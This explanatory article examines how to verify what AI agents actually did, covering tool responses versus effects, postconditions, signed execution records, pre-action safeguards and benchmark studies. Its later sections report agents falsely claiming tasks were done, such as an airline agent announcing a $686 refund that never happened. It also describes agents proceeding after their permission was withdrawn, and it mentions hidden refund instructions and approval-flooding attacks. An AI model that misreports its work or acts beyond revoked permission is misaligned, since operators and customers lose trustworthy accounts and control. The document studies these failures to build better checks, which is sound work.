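# Verifying what AI agents did: execution records, attestations and verdicts after the action

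## What is the difference between a tool's response and its effect?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that query a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. Verifying an agent's actions means finding out what changed in the outside system and whether the remaining account of that change is reliable. These are separate tasks because many ordinary tools can return "success" without having done the job.

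*Agentic Transaction* (2026), which applies the database notion of a transaction to agents, represents each step an agent takes as a triple of context, action and feedback. The context is the text given to the model, including the available tools. The action is the tool call the model chooses, and the feedback is what the environment returns. That feedback is the model's only information about what the tool did, unless the agent makes another call to check.

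Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open convention that the AI company Anthropic popularised in November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard. The model's request travels through a client library to a server, which passes it to the right tool, and the result returns the same way. According to the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request gives the tool's name and arguments, and the result carries some content plus a flag, `isError`. If the agent asks for a tool that does not exist, it gets a protocol error. If the tool exists but cannot do what the agent asked, for example because the departure date is in the past, the result arrives with the flag set to true. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of developer documentation,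 classes that second case as a *successful* result at the level of the protocol. "Success" can therefore mean that the messages got through or that the tool raised no error, but neither shows that the requested action happened. A tool may also declare a schema for its output, against which the client should validate the result, but this checks only the form, so a well-formed result with a refund number passes whether or not any money moved.

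### Four letters for a tool call

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call as a tuple (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*). Here *a* is the action the agent dispatches, *r* is the response the tool returns to the agent, and *S* and *S′* are the true states of the outside system before and after the dispatch. State means whatever is true of that system and matters to the task, such as the rows in a table or the messages in an outbox. The effect of the call is the change from *S* to *S′*. The paper calls the separate routes for response and effect the response channel and the effect channel, and the two may not match.

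Mansoor and colleagues call a tool atomic if and only if *r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*), meaning that the response *r* faithfully reports the change from state *S* to state *S′*. They present this definition as consistent with the database term, which describes a transaction that happens whole or not at all, but theirs is stricter. If a database commits a payment and then loses the connection before confirming it, the transaction is atomic in the database sense, but the call is non-atomic by their definition because the caller doesn't know what happened. They criticize earlier research on tool use, including the work that trained models to decide which tools to call and when, for assuming that *r* is a true account of *S′*.

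### One refund, four ways to go wrong

In an invented example, a customer paid $200 on order 4417 and returned one item. The shop tells an agent to refund $80 and notify the customer once. In *S*, the refund table has no row for order 4417 and the outbox has no message about it. The *S′* that the shop wants contains one $80 refund and one message. If the tools were atomic, the agent would call the refund tool, then the message tool, get two success codes and stop, and nobody would need to check the result. Mansoor and colleagues list four ways things can go differently.

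**Timeout after dispatch.** The payment provider books the refund, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent receives an error, although *S′* already contains the refund. If the agent assumes the request had no effect, it sends it again, and the customer gets $160 instead of $80. If the order had totaled only $80, the provider would probably have stopped the second refund. *Refund and cancel payments*, from the payment company Stripe, says that refunds cannot total more than the original charge. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a client can restore the connection and still not know whether its original request succeeded. It advises developers to treat the result of a 500 server error as indeterminate, because the operation may still have had side effects.

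The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label the client attaches to a request so that resending it with the same label does not repeat the operation. Stripe keeps these keys for at least 24 hours. A client that still has no answer by then should stop retrying and check whether the operation happened. The NSA points out that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency. Whoever builds the client therefore has to handle it, and may overlook it.

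A lost reply from the message tool is harder to repair, because a second notice about order 4417 stays in the customer's inbox. *Atomix* (2026) describes a runtime that lets tools run when the agent calls them but delays making their effects permanent. It sorts the effects of a travel booking by how far they can be undone. The flight hold is refundable, cancelling the hotel costs a fee, and the confirmation email, like the second notice, is irreversible.

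**Delayed visibility.** Suppose the refund goes through and the agent queries the refund table to check. Large systems often keep several copies of their data and guarantee only that the copies will agree eventually. If the query reaches a copy that has not yet received the update, it returns *S* instead of *S′*. The agent finds no refund and issues another, which it would not have done if it had trusted the tool's response.

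A tool can report success when its action only partly succeeded. Suppose the shop uses one tool to issue the refund and send the notification. The refund row appears and the mail service fails, but the tool still returns 200, the web's code for "OK". The tool could also return 200 when the row exists but its amount field is empty. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) describes a similar industrial case, in which a control system executes a configuration change and the affected service fails to restart, but the party that gave the order has already received confirmation that the dispatch succeeded.

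An agent's write can conflict with a change made after the agent read the data. Suppose the agent reads an order at 14:00 and finds no refund. At 14:01 a support worker refunds the $80 by hand, and at 14:02 the agent tries to issue the same refund. In the version that Mansoor and colleagues describe, the action fails because the state has changed, so the agent gets an error even though the customer already has the money. The result is worse if the system accepts the write. *Atomix* explains that this can happen because a lock on each single call does not cover the time between reading, planning and writing, so stale plans overwrite each other. For bank debits, Stripe warns that a customer can end up with two credits if the merchant issues a refund at the same time as the customer's bank opens a dispute.

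These four cases break the definition of atomicity in different ways. Timeouts and partial successes are faults in *r*. With delayed visibility, *r* may be accurate, but the later reading misleads. When the system rejects a conflict, *r* may also be accurate, but the agent's knowledge of *S* is out of date. In all four cases, what the agent believes about the system comes to differ from the system's actual state, even though the agent and tool each work as built. It matters which one has occurred, because checking the state again resolves most timeouts but can make the problem worse when visibility is delayed.

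The list does not quite cover real refunds, where a response can be true when it arrives but become unreliable later. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* explains that "Refunded" means Stripe has initiated the refund, which does not guarantee that the customer has received it. The customer usually sees the credit after 5 to 10 business days. If the card or account has a problem, the bank returns the money, which Stripe says can take up to 30 days. The status changes to failed only after that, though the shop has had a refund row the whole time. Any claim about an effect therefore needs a place and a time. "The provider's table showed the refund at 14:03" can be true even if "the customer had the $80 by the end of the month" is false.

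### Saying what should be true afterwards

A postcondition is a statement about the outside system that must be true if the action succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues, who go on to test a wrapper that checks postconditions before any retry, write it as a function *C*(*S′*) whose value is 1 if the state fully and correctly reflects all the expected effects, and 0 otherwise. For the refund:

*C*(*S′*) = (a refund row exists) ∧ (its amount is 80) ∧ (its order number is 4417) ∧ (exactly one message about it went to the customer)

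The sign ∧ means "and", so the whole expression is false if any condition is false. The later conditions catch partial success. A check that only tests whether a row exists would pass the row with the empty amount.

Even this version misses the double refund after a timeout, because "a refund row exists" is also true when two rows exist. Requiring "exactly one refund row" would catch it. The message count can also be ambiguous. Stripe sends its own refund email if the merchant has turned that option on and the customer's record has an email address. The customer could then receive two notices although the agent sent one, and only the shop can decide whether that counts as a failure.

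No program can work such things out from the tool call, since the request "refund 80 on order 4417" contains nothing about notifying anyone once. Mansoor and colleagues accept as a limitation of the approach that somebody has to write the postcondition for each task, and it is easy to leave something out. One of their own tasks requires exactly one welcome message to a new customer, but the printed postcondition covers only the customer's status and activation date. A postcondition also does not detect changes to anything it does not mention. If the agent also refunds order 4418 by mistake, *C*(*S′*) for order 4417 is still 1.

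### What remains afterwards

An auditor who arrives a month later cannot observe *S* or *S′* as they were. He has the records that people and programs left, and a few tools for judging them.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from some data. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that someone with that private key signed exactly those data. An attestation is a signed claim by an identified party. It proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. A verdict is the result a checker reaches by comparing evidence with a stated rule.

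*RFC 9334*, published by the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), provides terms for this. An attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims, and a claim is only "a piece of asserted information". A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues a result, and a relying party acts on that result. The document is about the trustworthiness of devices and software, but its division of roles also works well for refunds. It allows one entity to hold several roles at once, so a shop could sign its agent's records, check them and rely on them. An outsider would want to know if the shop did this.

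For order 4417, the auditor might find a log line with the time, the word "refund", the order number and the code 200. A program wrote that line as the request passed through it, and anyone with write access can change it unless someone has protected the file. The auditor may not find even that much, since many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal metadata, according to the NSA.

He might also find the agent's own summary, "I refunded $80 and let the customer know." The language model wrote that sentence from the tool responses in its context, so any error in *r* is repeated in the summary, and the model can add others. Unless the agent checked *S′* after acting, the summary contains no new information about it.

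An execution record is a structured account of one action, made at or just after execution, with enough detail to tie a particular request to a particular reported result. Once an identified party signs it, it is also an attestation. Morrow and Sogomonian propose a signed record of this kind, which they call an "execution receipt". They distinguish it from a log, which records that someone requested an action, because a receipt also records the outcome that the executing system claims and is signed at the time of the claim. Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from April 2026, not a standard, and it expired on October 6, 2026.

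The key word in that definition is "claims". Morrow and Sogomonian propose that the relying party verify a receipt by checking the signature, the signer's identity and the number that ties the receipt to one request, then comparing the claimed outcome with any available outside evidence. They concede that this comparison may not always be possible. Without it, the relying party knows only what the system claimed. In their control-system case, the receipt helps because it covers a check on whether the service restarted. If the system had signed the dispatch confirmation instead, the receipt would have been an authentic record of a success that never happened.

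The auditor reaches two verdicts, which require different evidence. The record verdict covers whether the record is authentic, and requires the record, the signer's public key and any fingerprints stored elsewhere. The outcome verdict covers whether the action achieved its outcome, and requires the postcondition and a view of the refund table and the outbox. Either verdict can be favorable when the other is not. The shop's server may sign "refunded and notified" after the mail service has failed, and the signature will still verify even though the customer received no message. Or an employee may edit the log by hand, which ruins it as evidence, even though the customer has received her $80 and exactly one message.

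## What do safeguards before an action leave unknown?

The refund for order 4417 could go wrong in four ways even though the agent asked for the right thing. Most safeguards that operators put around agents apply earlier, controlling whether a proposed action may start or what it may touch while it runs. A careful shop might use five of them.

An input filter scans the text that reaches the model, such as a customer's email with a hidden instruction to refund $8,000. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), filters on inputs and tool outputs are the most widely deployed defenses. They work on the text itself, so they can miss an attack hidden in its meaning, and they do not cover harm outside the session they monitor.

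Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, a principle that *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) takes from classical computer security. The refund agent might be allowed to issue refunds but not to change a customer's bank details. An agent can still receive broader permission than somebody approved. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a policy allows mail only within certain limits, but the system then issues a credential with a generic permission to send mail. Each component validates that credential correctly, and the agent can still send mail that the policy forbids.

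A policy gate checks a tool call against written rules, such as "refunds up to $100". *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines the gate as a function of the call, a "passport" with the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules. The gate returns ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE and a signed log entry. If the passport has expired, it returns DENY. The gate doesn't use a language model, so the same inputs always give the same decision.

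A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. It enforces these limits while the action runs, but somebody sets them beforehand. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sandbox protects the host machine but does not determine which outputs should go into the real workspace.

Human approval means that a person sees the proposed call and accepts or refuses it. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design in which rules, a trained classifier and a language model first examine each action, and the user sees only the cases they cannot settle. The design also limits the rate of approval requests, because an attacker could send so many harmless-looking ones that the user starts approving them by reflex.

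### A gate that demands evidence

A rule that checks only tool calls cannot establish whether the code an agent wants to deploy has passed its tests, because the call contains no test results. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a gate that gets such facts from the systems that hold them.

The agent has no authority to deploy code itself, so it asks a hub, which issues a random identifier for this one request and lists the attestations it requires. The agent collects one from the continuous-integration service (which builds and tests the code), one from the code-review system and one from the security scanner. Each source signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter an attestation or reuse it for another deployment. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and confirms that no attestation is missing.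 It then applies a policy that requires passing tests, at least 80% test coverage, approval from at least two reviewers, no unresolved review comments, and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities found by the scanner. If every check passes, the hub either deploys the code or gives the agent a narrowly scoped token to deploy it.

A decision made before an action can hardly do much more. Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no trials of it. He acknowledges that a signed fact may be false, as with any attestation, or may change before the attestation expires, and that a properly approved deployment may still serve the wrong goal.

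Suppose that in one case the tests really passed and the reviewers were right, so none of these weaknesses matters. The hub deploys the code to five servers, and two fail to restart. Every condition in the policy is still true, because none of them is about the servers.

### The argument, premise by premise

The deployment is one instance of a general argument:

1. A pre-execution safeguard decides on a proposal by comparing it with rules and with state that somebody read beforehand.
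2. The effect arises later, and usually in a system that the safeguard does not control.
3. The effect can go wrong while the proposal, the rules and the earlier reading stay exactly as they were.
4. So a run that will end well and a run that will end badly can look identical at the moment of approval, and the safeguard must give the same answer in both.
5. More safeguards of this kind therefore lower the chance that a bad proposal passes, but they cannot show whether an approved action took effect as approved.

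Chen and colleagues formalize step 4. They write an agent's run as a history *H* of events and use π<sub>M</sub>(*H*) for the part of it that a mechanism *M* can observe. If π<sub>M</sub>(*H*) = π<sub>M</sub>(*H′*), where *H* breaks the rules and *H′* does not, then *M* cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect through. They use this to explain why checks on single calls miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a secret key, summarize the log and post the summary to a chat channel, and each call is reasonable alone. The same reasoning applies to time, because when the hub approves the deployment, it can observe only what has happened so far, and that is the same whether or not two servers later fail.

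Even after an approval step, a deployed agent product can execute something the approval did not cover. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about such failures in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, nothing changed between approval and execution. For example, a user approved a command on a screen that left out some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after approval, such as the content of an approved script. Because Santos-Grueiro selected advisories for this kind of failure, they are evidence that it happens in real products but not of how often.

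Programmers call the second kind a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 user tasks to look for this flaw in agents. Their three countermeasures together reduced its rate in executed runs only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

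An action can also have the wrong effect when the approved request stays the same. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a user who approves one reimbursement email. As with the refund that timed out, the provider's reply gets lost, so the system authorizes a replacement and the recipient gets two emails, even though the original approval was correct. The paper calls this the "authorization-effect gap".

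### Three gates in numbers

Suppose agents make 10,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are bad, and each gate misses 10% of the bad proposals that reach it. One gate lets through 100 bad proposals, two let through 10 and three let through 1. If the three gates refuse no good proposals, they approve 9,001 actions. If 5% of those actions take effect wrongly, there are about 450 wrong effects. A fourth gate would probably stop the one remaining bad proposal, but there would still be about 450 wrong effects.

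The percentages are invented, and the multiplication works only if the gates' errors are independent. If all three rely on the same misleading description of a tool, they may all miss the same proposals, and in the worst case 100 get through instead of 1. This is a good reason to use mechanisms with different attack surfaces, as *Parallax* recommends. Real gates also refuse good proposals. Tong and colleagues found that the strictest setting of their system reduced the completion of legitimate tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points.

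A gate can also reduce the 5% somewhat. Blocking refunds to expired cards, for example, would prevent the failures those cards cause. But the shop would have to check what happened to the refunds it had approved to learn that expired cards were a problem, and to learn how many failures remained after the new rule.

### Eligible, executed, observed, acceptable

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, separates four statements about an action that people easily run together:

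- **Eligible to execute:** the hub has accepted the evidence for the deployment.
- **Executed:** the deployment command has run.
- **Outcome observed:** someone has queried the five servers and found that three are running the new version.
- **Outcome acceptable:** what they found meets the requirement, which three servers out of five presumably do not.

Koch defines eligibility as meeting five conditions: the gate has admitted the required claims, the verifiers are independent enough, the authority is valid, someone has dealt with the risks, and any exceptions are valid. A gate can confirm all five before the action, but the dispatch can still fail before it reaches the outside system, or a timeout can leave the outcome unknown.

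Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, builds a similar distinction into an agent system. Each action the system dispatches ends up as verified, failed or uncertain. A timeout counts as uncertain until evidence arrives from a source that does not merely repeat the tool's response. Creadore compares this system with Progent, CaMeL and MiniScope, three well-known systems for controlling agents' permissions and the flow of untrusted data, and finds that none of them focuses mainly on checking an action's effect. Creadore developed a rival system, but the finding fits the purpose of the other three.

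Koch's four statements do not always become true in order. An action can execute without being eligible, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) adds that an ALLOW decision does not by itself show that the execution depended on it. A check on the outcome cannot replace a check on permission either, because an ineligible action can still produce an acceptable outcome. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Where nothing enforced the withdrawal, four of the five models went ahead in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave every run full credit because it checks only the database.

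### A trusted system with an unknown outcome

Morrow and Sogomonian, who proposed the signed execution receipts described earlier, divide trust in an automated system into three concerns. Identity attestation covers whether the system was trustworthy at a given time, meaning it held a valid key and was running in the expected configuration. Execution outcome verification covers whether the system performed the claimed action and whether anyone else can confirm it. Communication covers how the claim reaches the party relying on it. They think existing standards cover identity well but largely omit execution outcome verification.

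Their example is the industrial control system mentioned earlier, whose service failed to restart even though the party that gave the order had received a success message. The system had passed every identity check and the message arrived intact, which satisfies two of the three concerns, but the change is only partly in place. In Koch's terms, the command has executed but nobody has observed the outcome. The case is hypothetical, but the failure doesn't require an attacker or a bad proposal.

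Morrow and Sogomonian also argue that identity checks remain necessary, because a record of an outcome is worth little if a compromised or substituted system produced it.

### Four objections

**Transactions and dry runs can tie the effect to the approval.** If a database checks the approval and writes the change in one indivisible step, nothing can go wrong between the two. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization and tested it with coding agents. In 12 runs with three of the models, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read it. All 12 runs published anyway when the publishing service did not check the permission again, and none did when it checked at the moment of writing. Tong and colleagues also limit each approval to at most one effect, even if a reply gets lost. All 210 of their trials with Stripe's test system ended as they had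 specified in advance.

These systems close part of the gap, but they depend on the outside service. The method of Tong and colleagues requires a provider that either commits the approval and the effect together or keeps a durable record of requests it has handled. Without one of these, an action whose reply gets lost stays "uncertain", and their system neither retries nor replaces it. The agent's side cannot fill this gap by saving a copy of the request locally, because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes, that does not create a record at the receiver. An action may also involve several services, as the refund and its notice do, and *Atomix* acknowledges that no layer above the tools can release effects at different services atomically. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly does not cover whether the task is completed.

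A dry run executes an action without lasting effects so that someone can inspect the result first. Chen and colleagues' system makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages until it has examined the whole task. In their test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before any effect became permanent, while rules modelled on existing defenses stopped 14. This leaves little unknown about a local file, because the system examines the changed file before making it permanent. The system succeeds by checking the effect, though, and so does *Agentic Transaction*, which lets a transaction commit only if its execution meets the task's conditions. The system can also read an outgoing message before releasing it, but it cannot check a delivery that has not happened yet.

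**Narrow permissions limit the damage.** *A Systematic Survey* describes least privilege as limiting the "blast radius" of a compromise. If the agent can refund at most $100 at a time, the 450 wrong effects in the example cost at most $45,000, provided each is a single refund, and the shop might decide that checking them isn't worth the trouble. That can be sensible when each action involves little money, but the shop needs some idea of the error rate to decide. A limit on each call also doesn't stop a retry from paying the same customer twice, or help a customer who never receives her $80.

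**A check after an irreversible action usually comes too late.** *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that payments and other outside effects often have no literal undo, and only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to roll back actions. Effort before such an action is therefore more useful than effort afterwards. *Atomix* holds irreversible actions back until the rest of the transaction is ready to settle. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, it released only the valid ones.

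A check after the action still affects what happens next. If the notice about order 4417 never left, the shop can send it now. If it went out twice, the shop can apologize and fix the fault before it affects the next 200 customers. Without the check, the agent has to guess whether to send the notice again, and a wrong guess either sends the customer a second notice, which can't be undone, or leaves them uninformed.

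On one view, a check after one action is also a check before the next, so the two kinds of safeguard differ only in which action they are described relative to. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub, for example, issues a signed receipt for each completed action, and a later action can require that receipt. In his medical example, an agent may prescribe for a transferred patient only if an earlier action to release her medical records has the status "executed".

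The objection is right about timing, and the start of the next step is a practical place for the check, but what the check reads matters more. The hub's receipt shows that the hub recorded the release as executed, not that the new clinic has the records. A query to the clinic's system would show whether it has them, either at the end of one step or at the start of the next. The last action in a task has no next step, so it needs a separate check.

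### What each safeguard is for

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats defensive layers as covering each other's gaps, and the same holds for checks before and after an action. Filters and policy gates are meant to catch proposed actions whose faults are visible in the request or in facts available beforehand. Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage from faults that get past them. Human approval is most useful for irreversible actions, provided the person sees exactly what will run. Checks at the moment of the write are meant for permissions that may be withdrawn at short notice.

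Records of these decisions remain useful after the action. *Faramesh* (2026) argues that execution logs alone cannot show why a system permitted an action. An auditor who knows that the refund arrived may therefore still need the gate's record to learn whether anyone had allowed it.

A check on the resulting state can show whether the action did what it was meant to do. Such checks take extra computation and do not automatically make agents better at their tasks. In Creadore's pilot with 12 command-line tasks, agents passed 17 of 36 trials both with and without an added layer of planning, verification and recovery. With the layer, they used about 37% more input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 51% more output tokens. Operators therefore have to choose which actions to check. The deployment to five servers is clearly worth checking, because one query to each server is enough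 to find the two that failed.

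## How often do agents claim success when the task failed?

If nobody queries the five servers after the deployment, the operator relies on the agent's closing message for the result. In a false success, the agent reports completion in that message, but the outside system shows that the task is incomplete. Researchers have counted such cases, but their percentages are easy to misread because some are shares of failed runs, some of completion claims, and some of all runs.

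### Customer-service agents

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. One program plays the customer while the agent answers and calls tools. Another program then compares the final state of the simulated systems with the state the task requires. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

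The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 616 of these, admitted the problem or left the task openly unfinished in 753, and ended with an unclear message in 361. In one false success, an airline agent told the customer that it had changed her reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of this.

False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline domain, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. Since most runs succeeded, the 616 false successes were about 6% of all runs. By domain, they were roughly 10% of the airline and retail runs and 0.4% of the telecom runs.

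Advani labelled the closing messages with two lists of text patterns. The first contains signs that the agent is claiming completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains signs that it is admitting failure or handing over, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message matches the first list and not the second. For example, a failed run that ends with "Your refund has been processed" is a false success, while one that ends with "You have been transferred to a human agent" is labelled unclear because it matches both lists.

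A human annotator classified 200 of the failed runs to check the labels, 100 from each of the two clear groups, and agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. The sample excluded the 361 unclear messages. If all of those were false claims, false claims would rise from 6% to about 10% of all runs. The patterns also don't identify which part of a message is untrue. For example, an agent may truthfully report that it cancelled a flight in a run that failed because it charged the wrong bag fee.

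The share of failures that ended in a success claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read its reasoning and found that it tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. A model with a lower share can still mislead more customers if it fails more often. For example, a model that fails in 5% of runs and claims success in 80% of those failures misleads 4 customers in 100, while one that fails in 30% of runs and claims success in 20% of those failures misleads 6.

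### Claims written to a database

The text patterns could have produced some of these results, so Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where nobody has to interpret an agent's wording. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a status field, and test programs check the apps' databases. A program can then compare the agent's claim with the test result.

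Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". Advani excluded two of the four agent designs from this count because they wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Including them would have raised the percentage, but a status that is always the same is not an assessment of the work. The count also excludes runs that stopped without writing a status.

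The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in the tau2-bench data. The two remaining designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and 71% of those runs had failed. This replication is good evidence that false success is not a product of the text patterns, but it is a poor guide to how often current agents falsely claim success.

When agents failed the easiest AppWorld tasks, they claimed success 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Easy tasks may still produce fewer false claims overall if agents fail at them less often.

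### Newer models

The best figures for models from late 2026 come from robotics. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connected two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, to simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks include setting up a chain of dominoes and inserting a graphics card. An episode ends only when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of time or turns, even if it has already reached the goal. A separate program judges the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects.

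When a robot task failed, Claude Code ended the episode by claiming completion 82.1% of the time, and Codex did so 70.9% of the time. Each agent attempted every task once with each of 13 ways of controlling the robot, for 390 episodes per agent. The published percentages correspond to 96 false claims in 117 failures for Claude Code, about a quarter of all its episodes, and 78 in 110 for Codex, about a fifth.

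| Runs | Study | Failed runs that ended in a success claim | Success claims that were false | False claims among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, eight model families | Advani | 36% | about 7% | 6% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | Advani | 76% | 71% | 41% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Code | Bai and colleagues | 82% | 26% | 25% |
| Robot tasks, Codex | Bai and colleagues | 71% | 22% | 20% |

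The first AppWorld figure covers only failed runs with a status, and the 7% for tau2-bench assumes that every successful run also ended in a claim of success. The share of success claims that are false is the most useful number for someone who has just read "done". That share depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on the agent's honesty, so the 26% for robot arms is not a reliable estimate for refund tasks.

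The robot agents had often received camera images that showed they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra only the last images each agent received before claiming success. On 23 tasks where such images can show the outcome, this judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it rarely rejected a true one. The agents had made most of these false claims without taking another look.

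Other recent work measures something different but suggests that the problem persists in newer models. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges each assessed 1,602 runs on requests from scientists. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%, so the frequency depends heavily on who is judging. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in its safety reports for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work.

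### How a false claim arises

In the refund example, the agent could believe something false because a tool's response was wrong or out of date. An agent can also receive an accurate report that an action failed and tell the user that it succeeded. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "state false report". The term also covers cases where a tool or environment returns a partial result or an unknown outcome and the agent reports the action as successful or complete. For example, an upload tool reports that three files arrived and two did not, and the agent tells the user that all five arrived.

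Wang and colleagues separate false claims about an agent's own progress from false statements about the outside world. If a hotel lookup fails and the agent invents an address, they class the error as factual, because it concerns the hotel rather than the agent's progress. Their benchmark tests whether a model can find such errors in a record of a run. It cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because most of its 596 runs are synthetic and the researchers inserted the faults.

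One of Codex's robot episodes comes close to a state false report. Codex had to set up dominoes so that they would topple toward a bell. In its closing message, it mentioned that one domino had fallen during handling but still declared the task complete, even though the fallen domino broke the chain.

In other cases, no response shows a failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". Every step had worked, but the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed, because the agent had pushed to the main repository and the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had accomplished. That percentage covers only claims already known to be unfaithful, so it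 does not show how often coding agents make unfaithful claims.

An agent may also never attempt the necessary change. In AppWorld, the calls that best predicted a false success were reads. For example, an agent would fetch a list of payments several times and then finish. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes in 95.4% of the failed runs of 11 models on office tasks, though it did not measure completion claims. When two of the models could describe the changes in text instead of making them, their average scores rose by 6.9 and 4.8 points. Grading an agent on its description would therefore have hidden some of these failures.

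Advani does not break down the 616 false successes by cause. A breakdown would matter to an operator because closer attention to error messages could prevent a false report about state, but would not have helped the coding agent, which received no error messages.

### The low rate in telecom

In telecom, agents falsely claimed success in only 15 of 442 failures. Only the agent can change the records in the airline and retail domains, but in telecom the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works. An agent that announces a repair too early may therefore hear at once that the phone is still broken. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one such domain, and that domain differs from the others in more than this.

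Chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 3% and 45% with this many failures. The text patterns might explain part of it. They cover refunds, bookings and orders, so a telecom agent's "your mobile data works now" would match neither list and would count as unclear. Unclear messages were 18% of the telecom failures. Even if all of them were false claims, the telecom rate would be about 21%, less than half the airline rate.

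The tasks themselves are harder to rule out as an explanation. Telecom agents may make fewer false claims because their failures are more obvious to any observer. A customer can tell whether her phone works, but a refund may go to the wrong card without the customer or the agent mentioning it.

An experiment with mechanical parts supports some of Advani's hypothesis. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) asked four models, all older than those in the robot study, to write code that produces parts such as flanges and brackets. They counted a silent failure when the agent claimed completion and the part was a valid solid but missed at least one requirement. With one attempt and no measurements of the part, agents failed silently in 22 of 156 cases. When they received measurements, the number fell to 14. It fell to 5 when the system also refused a completion claim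 until the agent had seen measurements of the final version.

Requiring the agent to see the result before claiming success therefore reduced false claims considerably. But the agent read the measurements itself, so the experiment does not show that the check has to be independent, as it is in telecom. (Whether agents can check their own work is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

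The robot study suggests that partial checks may do little to prevent false claims of success. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of single grasps and placements and reported any failures to the agent. Each condition had 60 episodes, 16 of which failed. The agent claimed completion in 14 of the failed episodes without the checks (87.5%) and 13 with them (81.2%).

### Finding false claims in transcripts

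An operator could use a second language model to judge from each transcript whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for suspected failure.

The judges were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

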